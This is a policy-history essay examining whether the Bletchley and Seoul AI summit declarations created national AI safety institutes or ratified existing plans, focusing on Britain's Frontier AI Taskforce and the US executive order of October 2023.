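# Did the Bletchley and Seoul declarations create AI safety institutions or endorse existing plans?

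## What the Bletchley and Seoul declarations say about institutions

The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Declaration are joint political statements on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments agreed on the first at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 November 2023, and on the second at a summit that South Korea and Britain co-hosted in May 2024. Over the same months, several governments set up AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models, research their risks or write guidance on them. Ministers and think tanks have often credited the summits with these institutes. However, Britain announced its institute before the Bletchley meeting, and other governments arrived with their own programmes. Whether the declarations created the institutes or endorsed existing plans depends on each institute's history and on the wording of the declarations.

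### The texts and their signatories

Both summits dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Five texts from the summits bear on institutions. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers the most countries. A day after its release, a smaller group of leaders met the heads of AI companies, and the UK government, as chair, recorded the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023).

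In May 2024 leaders of the same smaller group met online and adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). They attached the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) as an annex. Ministers from a larger group met the next day and issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

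| Text | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States; the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. |
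| Safety-testing statement | 2 November 2023 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States; the European Union; ten companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | The same ten countries and the European Union |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | The Bletchley countries except Brazil, China and Ireland, with Mexico and New Zealand; the European Union |

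The summits thus ran on two tracks. Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes them as a larger track that included China and a smaller one of American allies. Most of the explicit wording on institutes comes from the smaller track. China was absent from the Seoul Declaration, but so were 17 other Bletchley countries. Its absence from the wider ministerial statement is the better sign of a change.

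None of the five texts is legally binding, but this conclusion rests on interpretation because the texts do not say so themselves. O'Keeffe (2023), *The Bletchley Declaration*, a lawyer's note written days after the first summit, calls that declaration non-binding and voluntary. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, has been drafting guidance on this kind of document. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, explained on behalf of the Commission's drafting committee that the test is whether the participants intended to bind themselves. An express disclaimer is normally enough to show that they did not. Without one, lawyers weigh the available elements as a whole, and the document's label is not decisive.

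On that approach, the summit texts are clearly non-binding. The governments "affirm", "welcome", "resolve" and "strive", they soften several undertakings with phrases such as "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and they include no procedure for disputes or entry into force. The committee also accepted that a text that creates no obligations "as such" may still have legal relevance and may have binding effects within a participant's own legal system. A declaration therefore cannot oblige a government to open an institute, but a minister can still cite it when asking the treasury for money.

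### The institutional passages

The Bletchley Declaration is mostly about risks and principles. Its institutional content is in a two-part agenda near the end. In the first part, the governments plan to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks. The second part concerns "building respective risk-based policies across our countries", and lists transparency from companies, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and "developing relevant public sector capability and scientific research". That last item is the closest the declaration comes to an institute.

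That phrase requires very little. The governments note in the same passage that their approaches may differ with national circumstances, and a country could satisfy the wording by hiring a few specialists into a ministry or funding a university laboratory. The word "institute" does not appear in the Declaration, which sets no budget or deadline and names no office responsible for follow-up.

The governments also "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". This is a research network with no stated membership, not the later network of AI safety institutes, and the governments say it "encompasses and complements" other collaboration, existing and new. They refer to "existing international fora" four times in a short text. The only new mechanism they mention is the summit series itself, with a second meeting in 2024.

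The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concluded in *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* (2023) that the Declaration added no new global mechanism and was no advance on earlier principles from UNESCO and the OECD. That verdict is fair on institutions but too harsh on the passages about risk, in which the United States and China both acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

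The safety-testing statement of 2 November goes further. It says that governments "plan" to invest in "public sector capability" for testing models and for safety research, each according to its circumstances. They also plan to share evaluation results where they safely can, explore secondments of staff, and work towards common testing methods. The statement names the British institute, saying that Britain "has launched the AI Safety Institute" as its contribution to the collaboration. The participants welcomed "new and existing initiatives", including the institute, but the statement does not call on the other nine countries to found their own. Britain did offer to help partners develop their own capability, which is the closest any Bletchley text comes to spreading the institute model.

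Both Bletchley texts contain the phrase "public sector capability", and the second uses the British institute as its example. British drafters, who already had an institute to announce, plausibly chose a general phrase that would cover it and also suit countries with no such plans, though the texts alone cannot confirm this.

In three documents of 2 November, Britain used different words for this undertaking to invest. In the testing statement, governments "plan" to invest. The press release that closed the summit, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), calls this a "shared ambition". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says participating countries "committed" to state-led evaluation and safety research, again depending on their circumstances. France and Germany were more reserved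 in the remarks Britain printed in the press release, and neither promised a new body. France said it would take part by mobilising resources "already active on AI safety", and listed a European testing programme and a French research programme. Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice" of the British institute.

The leaders' texts first mention AI safety institutes as a general category in the fourth paragraph of the Seoul Declaration. In it, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" by their governments to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant bodies, including supervisory ones. A government that had no institute and wanted none could sign, because a research programme or a regulator would also count. The clause endorses efforts already under way, whereas a promise to found institutes would have needed wording such as "we will each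 establish".

In the annex, the leaders follow the same pattern and "commend the collective work to create or expand" government-backed institutions, work that was already done or in progress. They say cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, building evaluations and data sets together, and monitoring harms and safety incidents. In the last paragraph they "articulate our shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". This is the clearest reference in the institutional passages to something that did not yet exist, but it sets no date, names no members and provides for no secretariat.

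The ministers who met the next day affirmed the "unique role" of AI safety institutes and planned to share best practices and evaluation data sets "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". The words "or other relevant institutions" were necessary because many of the 27 countries that joined the statement had no institute.

### Founding events or occasions for announcements

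Descriptions of these texts tend to overstate what they contain. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, an article for the organisation All Tech Is Human, says the concept of an AI safety institute "was first introduced and formalised through the Bletchley Declaration", but the Declaration contains no such concept. A few paragraphs later, the article traces the model to a British taskforce of April 2023 that the government afterwards renamed, which is hard to reconcile with a first introduction in November.

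*The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024), from the American think tank Brookings, makes a subtler change. It describes the Seoul Declaration as including "an agreement to create or expand AI safety institutes", and the annex as committing its signatories to an international network. But in the Declaration the leaders only supported *efforts* to create or expand institutes, and in the annex they only stated an *ambition* for a network. Belfield likewise writes that the ten countries and the EU agreed to form the network through the Seoul Declaration.

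These readings have some basis in the UK government's press release *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), issued on the day of the Seoul leaders' session. It presented the annex as an agreement that "has committed nations to work together to launch" the network. A reader who relied on it would reasonably expect a firmer text than the one the leaders adopted.

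British ministers also claimed that other governments had copied Britain's institute, which is different from saying that those governments had carried out a declaration. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in the same release that Britain had launched the first institute at Bletchley and that "numerous countries followed suit". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said other nations had answered a "call to arms". Both had an interest in taking credit.

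Others credit the summits with helping to bring about the institutes. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* (2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats the Declaration as a statement of intent and counts the launch of the British and American institutes as a major tangible outcome of the summit. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford policy memo, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) list national institutes among the series' early achievements. They argue that the involvement of heads of state pushed governments to act and that regular meetings turned discussion into commitments. Their account draws on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, which gave them inside knowledge but also means that they relied partly on people whose work they were assessing.

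Belfield co-wrote that memo, but he gives a more modest account in his own paper. He writes that summits serve partly to provide a venue and a "hook" for state announcements, such as the American executive order on AI, which President Biden signed just before Bletchley. On this view, governments bring their own plans to a summit because the press will be there. The Lowy commentary is more critical, saying that the order "effectively pre-empted the summit" and suggesting that the testing statement may have been a way to internationalise steps Washington was already taking.

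The two views conflict less than they seem to, because "outcome of the summit" can mean either that a government announced an institute there or that the institute exists because of the summit. A government can announce an institute at a summit that wasn't the reason for creating it.

### Four relations and how to tell them apart

*Creation*, the strongest relation between a summit and an institute, means that the institute would not exist without the summit or its text. *Acceleration* is weaker. The government would have made the decision anyway, but the summit leads it to decide sooner or on a larger scale. *Relabelling* gives an existing body or programme a new name or title while its staff, money and tasks stay largely the same. *Ratification* is a declaration's approval of something that a government had already decided. It does not refer here to the legal act of ratifying a treaty,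 which does not apply to non-binding texts.

One institute can fall under several of these at once. A government might rename a team (relabelling), enlarge it earlier than it otherwise would have (acceleration), and then get other governments' approval at a summit (ratification). The interesting question would then be how much each contributed to the institute's eventual size and work.

Four kinds of evidence help show whether a declaration created an institution or endorsed an existing plan. The most obvious is the date of the government's decision, which is often well before the launch, since governments time launch ceremonies for publicity. If a government had decided to set up a body before the Declaration existed, the Declaration did not create it.

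The source of an institute's funding also helps show whether a declaration created it or endorsed an existing plan. Funds transferred from an earlier programme point towards ratification or relabelling. New funds suggest creation or acceleration, provided that the government spends them. A sum in a press release may combine old money with new.

The best way to check whether an institute is an existing body under a new name is to compare its staff before and after the change. The UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a team to evaluate models, would "evolve to become" the institute. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, kept his post, and its advisory board moved across with him. That looks like relabelling, but the change was more than a new name because it also put a temporary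 unit "on a permanent footing", as the government described it.

The last test is whether an institute's legal basis developed independently of the summit, for instance from a bill that legislators had been debating for years, or whether officials drew it up with the summit in mind. That basis may be a statute, an executive order, a ministerial decision or only a line in a department's budget. Because the declarations create no legal duties, it always lies in domestic law or administration, or in European Union law. The legal basis also affects how long an institute lasts, since a new government can usually withdraw an order more easily than it can repeal a statute.

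None of this shows directly what would have happened without the summit. Showing that the summit created an institution is especially hard, because it requires evidence that no earlier plan existed and some sign that the summit prompted the new one. Showing that it accelerated an existing plan requires an earlier version with a later date or a smaller budget, and governments seldom publish plans they have since replaced.

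### Why the order of events does not settle the matter

An institute that a government announced before 1 November 2023 was not necessarily independent of Bletchley, because governments may act in anticipation of a summit. Britain had announced the summit in June 2023, so officials in many capitals had months to prepare something to bring. On 26 October, Sunak "previewed the summit by announcing" Britain's new institute, according to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023).

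Several announcements came in the days before the meeting. Britain published a discussion paper on frontier risks on 25 October, and Sunak gave his speech a day later. Seven leading AI companies released their safety policies on 27 October. On 30 October the G7, the group of large advanced economies, issued a code of conduct for AI developers. Biden signed his order at about the same time, and on 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American institute in a speech at the US embassy in London. The summit may have caused some of these actions, but the text of the Declaration can hardly have caused any of them.

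The announcements may have bunched around the summit because the approaching meeting forced ministers to settle questions they would otherwise have left open. In that case, the summit accelerated or even created what they announced. Or ministers may have already had finished plans and picked a week when the world's press was in England, in which case the summit changed little beyond the date of a speech. The timing would look the same either way, so telling the two apart requires evidence from before the announcements, such as earlier drafts, budget lines and people already at work.

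On 4 September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit, Britain published five objectives for it, none of which mentions new public bodies. The closest one concerns possible collaboration on safety research, including evaluating models and developing standards. This weakens the idea that governments were preparing institutes because the host had asked them to, though it does not rule out private encouragement or a wish to match Britain after 26 October.

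An institute that opened after a declaration may have had other causes, because governments had a common reason to act whether or not they met. Brookings points out that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, authorities in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China all stepped up their work on the safety of such systems. An institute that opened in 2024 may have resulted from that concern, the British example, a summit or a domestic programme that took a year to mature.

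The Bletchley summit could have had a large effect through its deadline, its publicity and the contacts it brought about, even if the text of the Declaration changed almost nothing. Britain described the launch of its institute as a contribution to the testing collaboration that leaders had agreed that afternoon, and did not claim that the Declaration required it. On the same day, Britain announced partnerships with the new American institute and the government of Singapore, neither of which depended on the text of the Declaration.

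The text had an effect of its own only if someone later used it, whether a minister quoted it in a budget request, officials took it as their mandate, or governments built on a particular clause. The strongest candidate is the clause in the Seoul annex that states an ambition for a network. In November 2024, representatives of nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), whose mission statement begins by "affirming and building on" the Seoul Statement of Intent.

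## Britain: from the Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Safety Institute

Even in Britain, which hosted the summit and is the most likely place for the Bletchley Declaration to have created an institute, the plans came first. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced in the spring of 2023, and Sunak announced the institute itself six days before the Declaration. A small group of officials and advisers prepared both the institute and the summit, so it is hard to treat one as the cause of the other.

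### A taskforce to build and adopt AI

The idea of a national programme for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, dates from at least December 2022. That month the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government, wrote a memo urging rapid action to build national capability. A subgroup followed it with a briefing, *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023). The council wanted Britain to lead internationally in the technology, which is a different aim from testing models for dangers.

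The government announced a taskforce in March 2023, in an update to its foreign and security strategy. On 24 April, Sunak and his technology secretary, Donelan, gave the new Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million in start-up funding and had it report directly to them (UK government, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*). They modelled it on the taskforce that had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency, advised on the taskforce until it had a chair, and TIME later credited him with helping to design it.

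The taskforce announced in April had a different job from the institute announced in November. The government planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, and it expected the first public-service pilots within six months. Ministers talked about productivity, "sovereign" capability and better health care. They also mentioned safety often, but mostly because they thought firms and the public would adopt AI sooner if they trusted it. Donelan came closest to the institute's mission when she called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop and promised the taskforce would prioritise them.

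The April announcement does not mention a summit. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed a global AI summit in London, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation. But the government did not announce one until more than six weeks after it had funded the taskforce. The text of the Declaration therefore had no influence on the taskforce or its first £100 million, and the summit probably had none either.

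### The summit and the turn to safety

In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of three leading AI companies in Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to this meeting and reports Sunak's recollection that the executives admitted the pace of development had surprised even them. This account omits the taskforce, which already existed, but the meeting may help to explain why the taskforce's work changed.

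TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, drawing on two people with knowledge of the meeting. They recalled that Sunak moved the conversation from economic opportunities to risks and asked why the executives had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By their account, he also invited the executives to the summit and got each of them to agree that the taskforce could test new models before release. If they are right, the summit and the testing programme came up in the same conversation.

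The order of events in this account is a little doubtful. TIME puts the meeting about three weeks before Sunak's 12 June speech, or around 22 May, but the government's announcement of the summit puts the experts' warning in the week before 7 June. The executives may have signed the statement before it was published, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations.

The government announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day Sunak met President Biden at the White House, in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. It promised a summit "this autumn" and listed the taskforce and its £100 million among the steps Britain had already taken. On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that the three companies had committed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes.

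On 18 June the government named the taskforce's chair in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the *Financial Times* in April that companies were racing towards "God-like" AI. By then the government's description of the taskforce had changed. Its key focus for the coming months would be safety research "in the run up to" the summit, and it would also inform work on international safety standards. The announcement did not mention the earlier plans for public-service pilots and procurement.

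This is the earliest sign that the summit affected the body that became the institute. It isn't conclusive, because the executives' visit and the experts' warning came in the same few weeks and could have influenced ministers on their own. The choice of Hogarth also suggests that ministers already wanted more attention to severe risks. Still, the government tied the new safety work to the summit's timetable more than four months before the Bletchley declaration.

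The access pledge was vaguer than Sunak's speech implied. According to TIME, officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical terms. They first asked for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the companies refused. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface, and some conceded privately that asking had been a mistake. Under the eventual compromise, the companies kept no logs of the government's tests, and the testers entered no classified information into the models. Two months after the pledge, Hogarth would not tell TIME what access the government had secured (*Ian Hogarth*, 2023).

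### Building the team before November

When Hogarth joined the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, it had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate to become an adviser in April. Hogarth measured his progress by the total years of frontier AI experience in his research team. The department's total was three years in June.

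The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) took its new name on 7 September, the day it published its first progress report. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written statement of 19 September, the government said the name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risks at the frontier of AI. The old remit remained, and the statement gave the taskforce three lines of work, which were safety research, strengthening Britain's AI capability and finding uses for frontier models in the public sector.

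The taskforce also gained a seven-member advisory board, which included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, Anne Keast-Butler. Clifford became vice-chair while serving as one of Sunak's representatives for the summit, and the government said he would "unite" the taskforce's work with the summit preparations. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office. Legally the taskforce was an ordinary part of the department. The department's top civil servant was answerable for its spending, and the Treasury applied its usual controls.

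Hogarth used the summit to recruit researchers, telling them that it was "just 8 weeks away" and a critical moment to influence AI safety. He also arranged several of the taskforce's first collaborations around the summit's date. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, would help plan the research programme "in the run up to the summit", and ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety agreed to work with the taskforce in the weeks before it.

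In its second progress report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported 150 years of research experience and 11 partner organisations. New team members included Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI. For the first day of the summit, the team had prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Since June, taskforce and summit staff had held ministerial or senior-level talks with more than 30 countries.

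The taskforce helped prepare the summit, so any influence between the two ran in both directions. It supplied part of the evidence that governments discussed at Bletchley, and its staff worked alongside the officials negotiating with the countries that would attend.

### Sunak's speech and the launch

Sunak announced the institute at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. In the speech, published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he argued that companies should not be the only ones testing their own systems, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He presented a testing body inside government as an alternative to rushing to regulate, asking how Parliament could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

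Sunak explained the decision by what Britain had already done. The government had put £100 million into the taskforce and recruited respected researchers, and "because of the unique steps we've already taken" it could now go further. He said the companies' access pledges left Britain well placed to open the first such institute. He then turned to the second part of his plan, which was the summit and a proposal for an international expert panel. He said his government would "push hard to agree" the future declaration, but he did not make the institute depend on it.

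In April the government had intended the £100 million for infrastructure and procurement, but by October he was describing it as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". The new description partly reflected a real change in the taskforce's work, although the comparison with other countries relied on money that the government had first announced for a broader purpose.

The institute also had a written mission by 30 October, two days before governments released the Declaration. In the second progress report, Hogarth wrote that it would "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The same words appear in the institute's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the government presented to Parliament and published when the institute launched on 2 November.

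The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's print version of the founding document has a production stamp of 13:00 on 1 November, the first day of the summit. By then, officials had written that the institute would share test results with other countries "as agreed at the AI Safety Summit", but the leaders and companies did not meet to agree on testing until the following afternoon. Host governments normally draft ahead because they usually know roughly what their guests will accept. Still, officials planned the institute around an agreement they expected, rather than designing it afterwards to carry the agreement out.

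### What changed on 2 November

The department called the institute "an evolution" of the taskforce, and a comparison of the two bears this out.

| | Taskforce, autumn 2023 | Institute, from 2 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth |
| Advisers | External Advisory Board | The same board |
| Researchers | A team with 150 years of combined experience | The same team, as the "initial core" |
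| Company access | "Early or priority access", promised in June | The government would seek the same access for the institute |
| Computing | Help from Downing Street's data science team; future use of the Isambard-AI supercomputer | Priority access to the national AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI |
| Tasks | Safety research, national AI capability, public-sector uses | Testing models, safety research, exchange of information |
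| Money | An initial £100 million | The 2024–25 amount every year to the end of the decade, on a condition |
| Intended lifetime | Not stated | Permanent |

The staff barely changed when the taskforce became the institute. Nate Burnikell, for example, ran the taskforce's safety work and went on to hold several senior posts at the institute. The government promised to recruit more technical experts and appoint a chief executive, but it had no new research staff to present on the day of the launch. Hogarth later numbered the institute's first progress report as the third in the series the taskforce had begun.

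Access to computing changed somewhat more. The taskforce had already helped the department and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, and it expected to use the machine for its larger experiments. The founding document then gave the institute priority over other users. The supercomputers had their own budget and would have gone ahead without the institute.

The clearest organisational change was that the institute took over safety research and evaluations, while the department kept, as ordinary policy functions, the work on public-sector uses and on strengthening British AI. This completed a shift that had begun in June and removed what had been the main purpose of the April money. Hogarth later wrote of a "larger mission", which is also fair, because the institute took on more within its narrower field. It was to share findings with other governments, companies and the public, and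 to house the secretariat for an international scientific report. It had no regulatory powers and would not certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release a model.

The institute's permanence was also new. The Frontier AI Taskforce was modelled on the vaccine taskforce, so it could have been expected to close when its job was finished. Neither the April announcement nor the two progress reports of autumn 2023 set out a plan for a lasting organisation, except where Hogarth reported Sunak's speech. In the founding document, the department called the institute "a new institution established for the long-term".

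The financial promise behind those words was conditional. The government would continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". The department did not give the 2024–25 figure or say how much of the £100 million would stay with the functions that did not move to the institute. A later government could decide that the requirement had lapsed, and Sunak had to hold an election by January 2025. The institute also had no statute to protect it, so its legal position was much like the taskforce's, although the government had stated its intentions more strongly.

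The companies had promised the taskforce access, and under the founding document officials would "seek" the same access for the institute rather than simply carry the pledges over. The testing agreement of 2 November was therefore useful to the institute in a way the Declaration was not, because it gave officials a new public commitment from a larger group of companies.

### Whether the summit worked as a deadline

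The closest thing to hard evidence is Hogarth's own measure of progress, his team's combined years of experience. By that measure, hiring peaked just before the summit and fell sharply afterwards. The team added 47 years of experience in the 11 weeks before 7 September, about four a week, and 100 more in the seven weeks before 30 October, about 14 a week. From November to January the total rose only from 150 to 168, at most two a week.

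The measure is crude, because one senior researcher can add ten years, and a young team may speed up because its first recruits attract others. Part-time academics may also have counted in full. But Hogarth's explanation for the slower months is also consistent with a deadline. In *AI Safety Institute* (2024), his report of 5 February, he wrote that he had used the period after the summit to "consolidate and strengthen" the team. Krueger had returned to academic work, and Hogarth and Chowdhury had agreed to find other ways of working together. So some of the autumn team had come for the summit or left soon after it.

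The AI Safety Institute kept growing, from 23 technical researchers in February 2024 to more than 30 in May, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). The government would have had little reason to keep hiring if the taskforce had been mainly a display for visiting leaders.

In the February report, Hogarth also credited the summit, and the taskforce's demonstrations there, with two outcomes: AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, and Sunak and Donelan decided to "double down on the bet they had made" on the taskforce by giving it a longer-term basis. Later in the report, he listed the institute among the things the summit had "kicked off".

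Hogarth was close to the decision, and he acknowledges in his phrase about a bet that the institute continued something older. But his sequence cannot be quite right, because Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, before any leader had seen a demonstration at Bletchley. The summit itself therefore cannot have persuaded ministers, though preparations for it may have. The report was also partly a job advertisement for the institute, and its author had good reason to present the summit as a success.

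A year after the launch, Ilott and Leung, by then the institute's director and chief technology officer, gave a similar account in *Our First Year*. They wrote that world leaders had gathered and recognised that AI could do catastrophic harm, and that the British government "responded" by launching the institute. In fact, the government had announced the institute before the leaders met. Ilott and Leung counted their first year from the launch, whereas Hogarth had counted the organisation's age from June 2023, when he took up his post, so how new the institute seems depends partly on the starting date.

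The institute and the Bletchley summit appear to share an origin, since some of the same people worked on both. *Henry De Zoete*, an official UK government biography, credits De Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, with leading the establishment of the institute and the summit. Rajkumar co-founded the institute and co-created the summit, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. When he left government in August 2024, his colleague Hogarth said that he had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen, and another colleague, Clifford, praised his part in 18 months of growth in the government's AI expertise, according to the technology news site UKTN (2024). That period began in early 2023, before the summit was announced.

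Biographies tend to give their subjects too much credit, and these don't record how ministers took the decision. But they make it unlikely that the summit came first and led to the institute, because a few people in Downing Street and the technology department were pursuing both for the same reasons. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman's history also describes the institute and the summit as two parts of the British response to ChatGPT.

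The summit's effect on company access is easier to trace, but it is smaller than British officials suggested. Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that the institute was putting the Bletchley agreement "into practice" and had begun to test models before release. In May he reported "real engagement" from the leading companies since the agreement. However, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised early access in June 2023, before the summit. By January 2025 TIME could identify three frontier models that the institute had tested before launch, all from companies that had made the June pledge: OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No other signatory's model was publicly known to have been tested before launch. The institute may have tested others in private, and the Bletchley agreement may have made the first three companies more willing to keep their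 word.

### Ratification, relabelling or acceleration

The Bletchley Declaration did not create the British institute. The taskforce, its money, most of its staff and its safety work all predated 1 November, as did the decision to make it permanent. Sunak did not need a declaration to make that decision, and in his speech he treated the Declaration as a separate goal. The Declaration's wording on public sector capability could only endorse his choice. When other governments and the companies welcomed the institute on 2 November, Hogarth called their support "an important validation", which is close to ratification.

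That verdict applies only to the declaration's text, and the summit itself had a larger effect. The approaching date sped up hiring and shaped the early research programme. It also gave Hogarth an argument for recruiting people whom the government could not pay industry rates. It probably helped turn a taskforce for adopting AI into one for testing it, although the Downing Street meeting and the choice of chair are rival explanations.

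It is harder to judge whether the summit made the taskforce permanent. The taskforce was 18 weeks old, by Hogarth's count, when he reported that it would become an institute. It already had funding for 2024–25, so its budget did not force ministers to settle its future in October 2023, and the summit is the best explanation for the timing. The summit's role in the decision itself is less clear. The government had recruited dozens of specialists and secured access to unreleased models, so it would have had good reasons to keep the team, and would have had to decide within about a year. No published document shows an earlier plan for a permanent body or a later date for one, so it remains an inference that the summit brought the decision forward.

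Britain most likely renamed an existing taskforce, narrowed its mission and extended its life, and the summit probably brought the extension forward. The summit created the institute only if the taskforce would otherwise have closed or gone back to its original work on adoption, and nobody involved has publicly claimed that it would have.

Britain is also an unusual test of what summits do, because it set its own deadline. Sunak chose to host the summit, and his advisers prepared the institute as one of his announcements around it. The taskforce therefore sped up because of his own promise to host, which he made public on 7 June, and not because of a commitment to other governments.

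## The United States: the October 2023 executive order and the AI Safety Institute

The British institute grew out of an existing team, whereas the United States assigned the tasks before it had an institute. On 30 October 2023 President Biden gave most of these tasks to a federal standards agency, in an executive order that does not provide for a safety institute. Two days later, in England, Vice President Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a US institute. The order predates the Bletchley Declaration by only two days, and the White House released it with the summit in mind.

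### What existed before the order

The agency was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, and NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST (2023) describes the framework as a voluntary resource that helps organisations manage the risks of their AI systems and make those systems more trustworthy. NIST had also written a roadmap for further work on evaluating AI systems, and a public working group was already advising it on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

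Meanwhile the White House dealt with AI companies directly. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, ran its AI strategy. According to a profile of him, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, the White House called in the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic in May 2023 and asked them to return within a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then worked out a document with the companies, and in July the White House announced their voluntary commitments to let third parties test their systems before release, report vulnerabilities and protect their models from theft. Critics called the commitments toothless, and officials answered that this was what they could get in a month. Fifteen companies had signed by the autumn.

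NIST released its framework more than four months before Britain announced the summit. The companies made their commitments about six weeks after that announcement, but the commitments grew out of talks the White House had begun in May. They did not specify what counted as an adequate test or who in government would judge the results.

### What Biden told NIST to do

In section 4.1 of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden gave the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days, until late July 2024, to complete a set of tasks on AI safety.

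NIST had to write guidelines and best practices for developing and deploying safe AI systems, including a generative AI companion to the Risk Management Framework and a companion to an existing framework for secure software. Biden also told the agency to launch "an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", focusing on those that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

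The section also covers red-teaming, in which testers try to find a system's flaws, often by behaving as attackers would. NIST was to set out procedures for developers to red-team their own models, especially "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as large general-purpose models that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for instance by making it easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. NIST was also to work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to help make testing environments available.

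The order also required companies to report their training plans and the results of their red-team tests to the government. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence. He told the Energy Department to build its own tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and similar threats. NIST would write the guidance.

Biden's executive order neither created nor named an AI safety institute. Its closest reference is a statement in the opening principles that safe AI requires "policies, institutions, and, as appropriate, other mechanisms" for testing systems before use. The order does mention AI institutes with other purposes: the National AI Research Institutes, an existing research programme to which the National Science Foundation was to add at least four institutes, and institutes to help small businesses develop and commercialise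 AI. The fact sheet that the White House issued with the order, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), does not mention a safety institute either.

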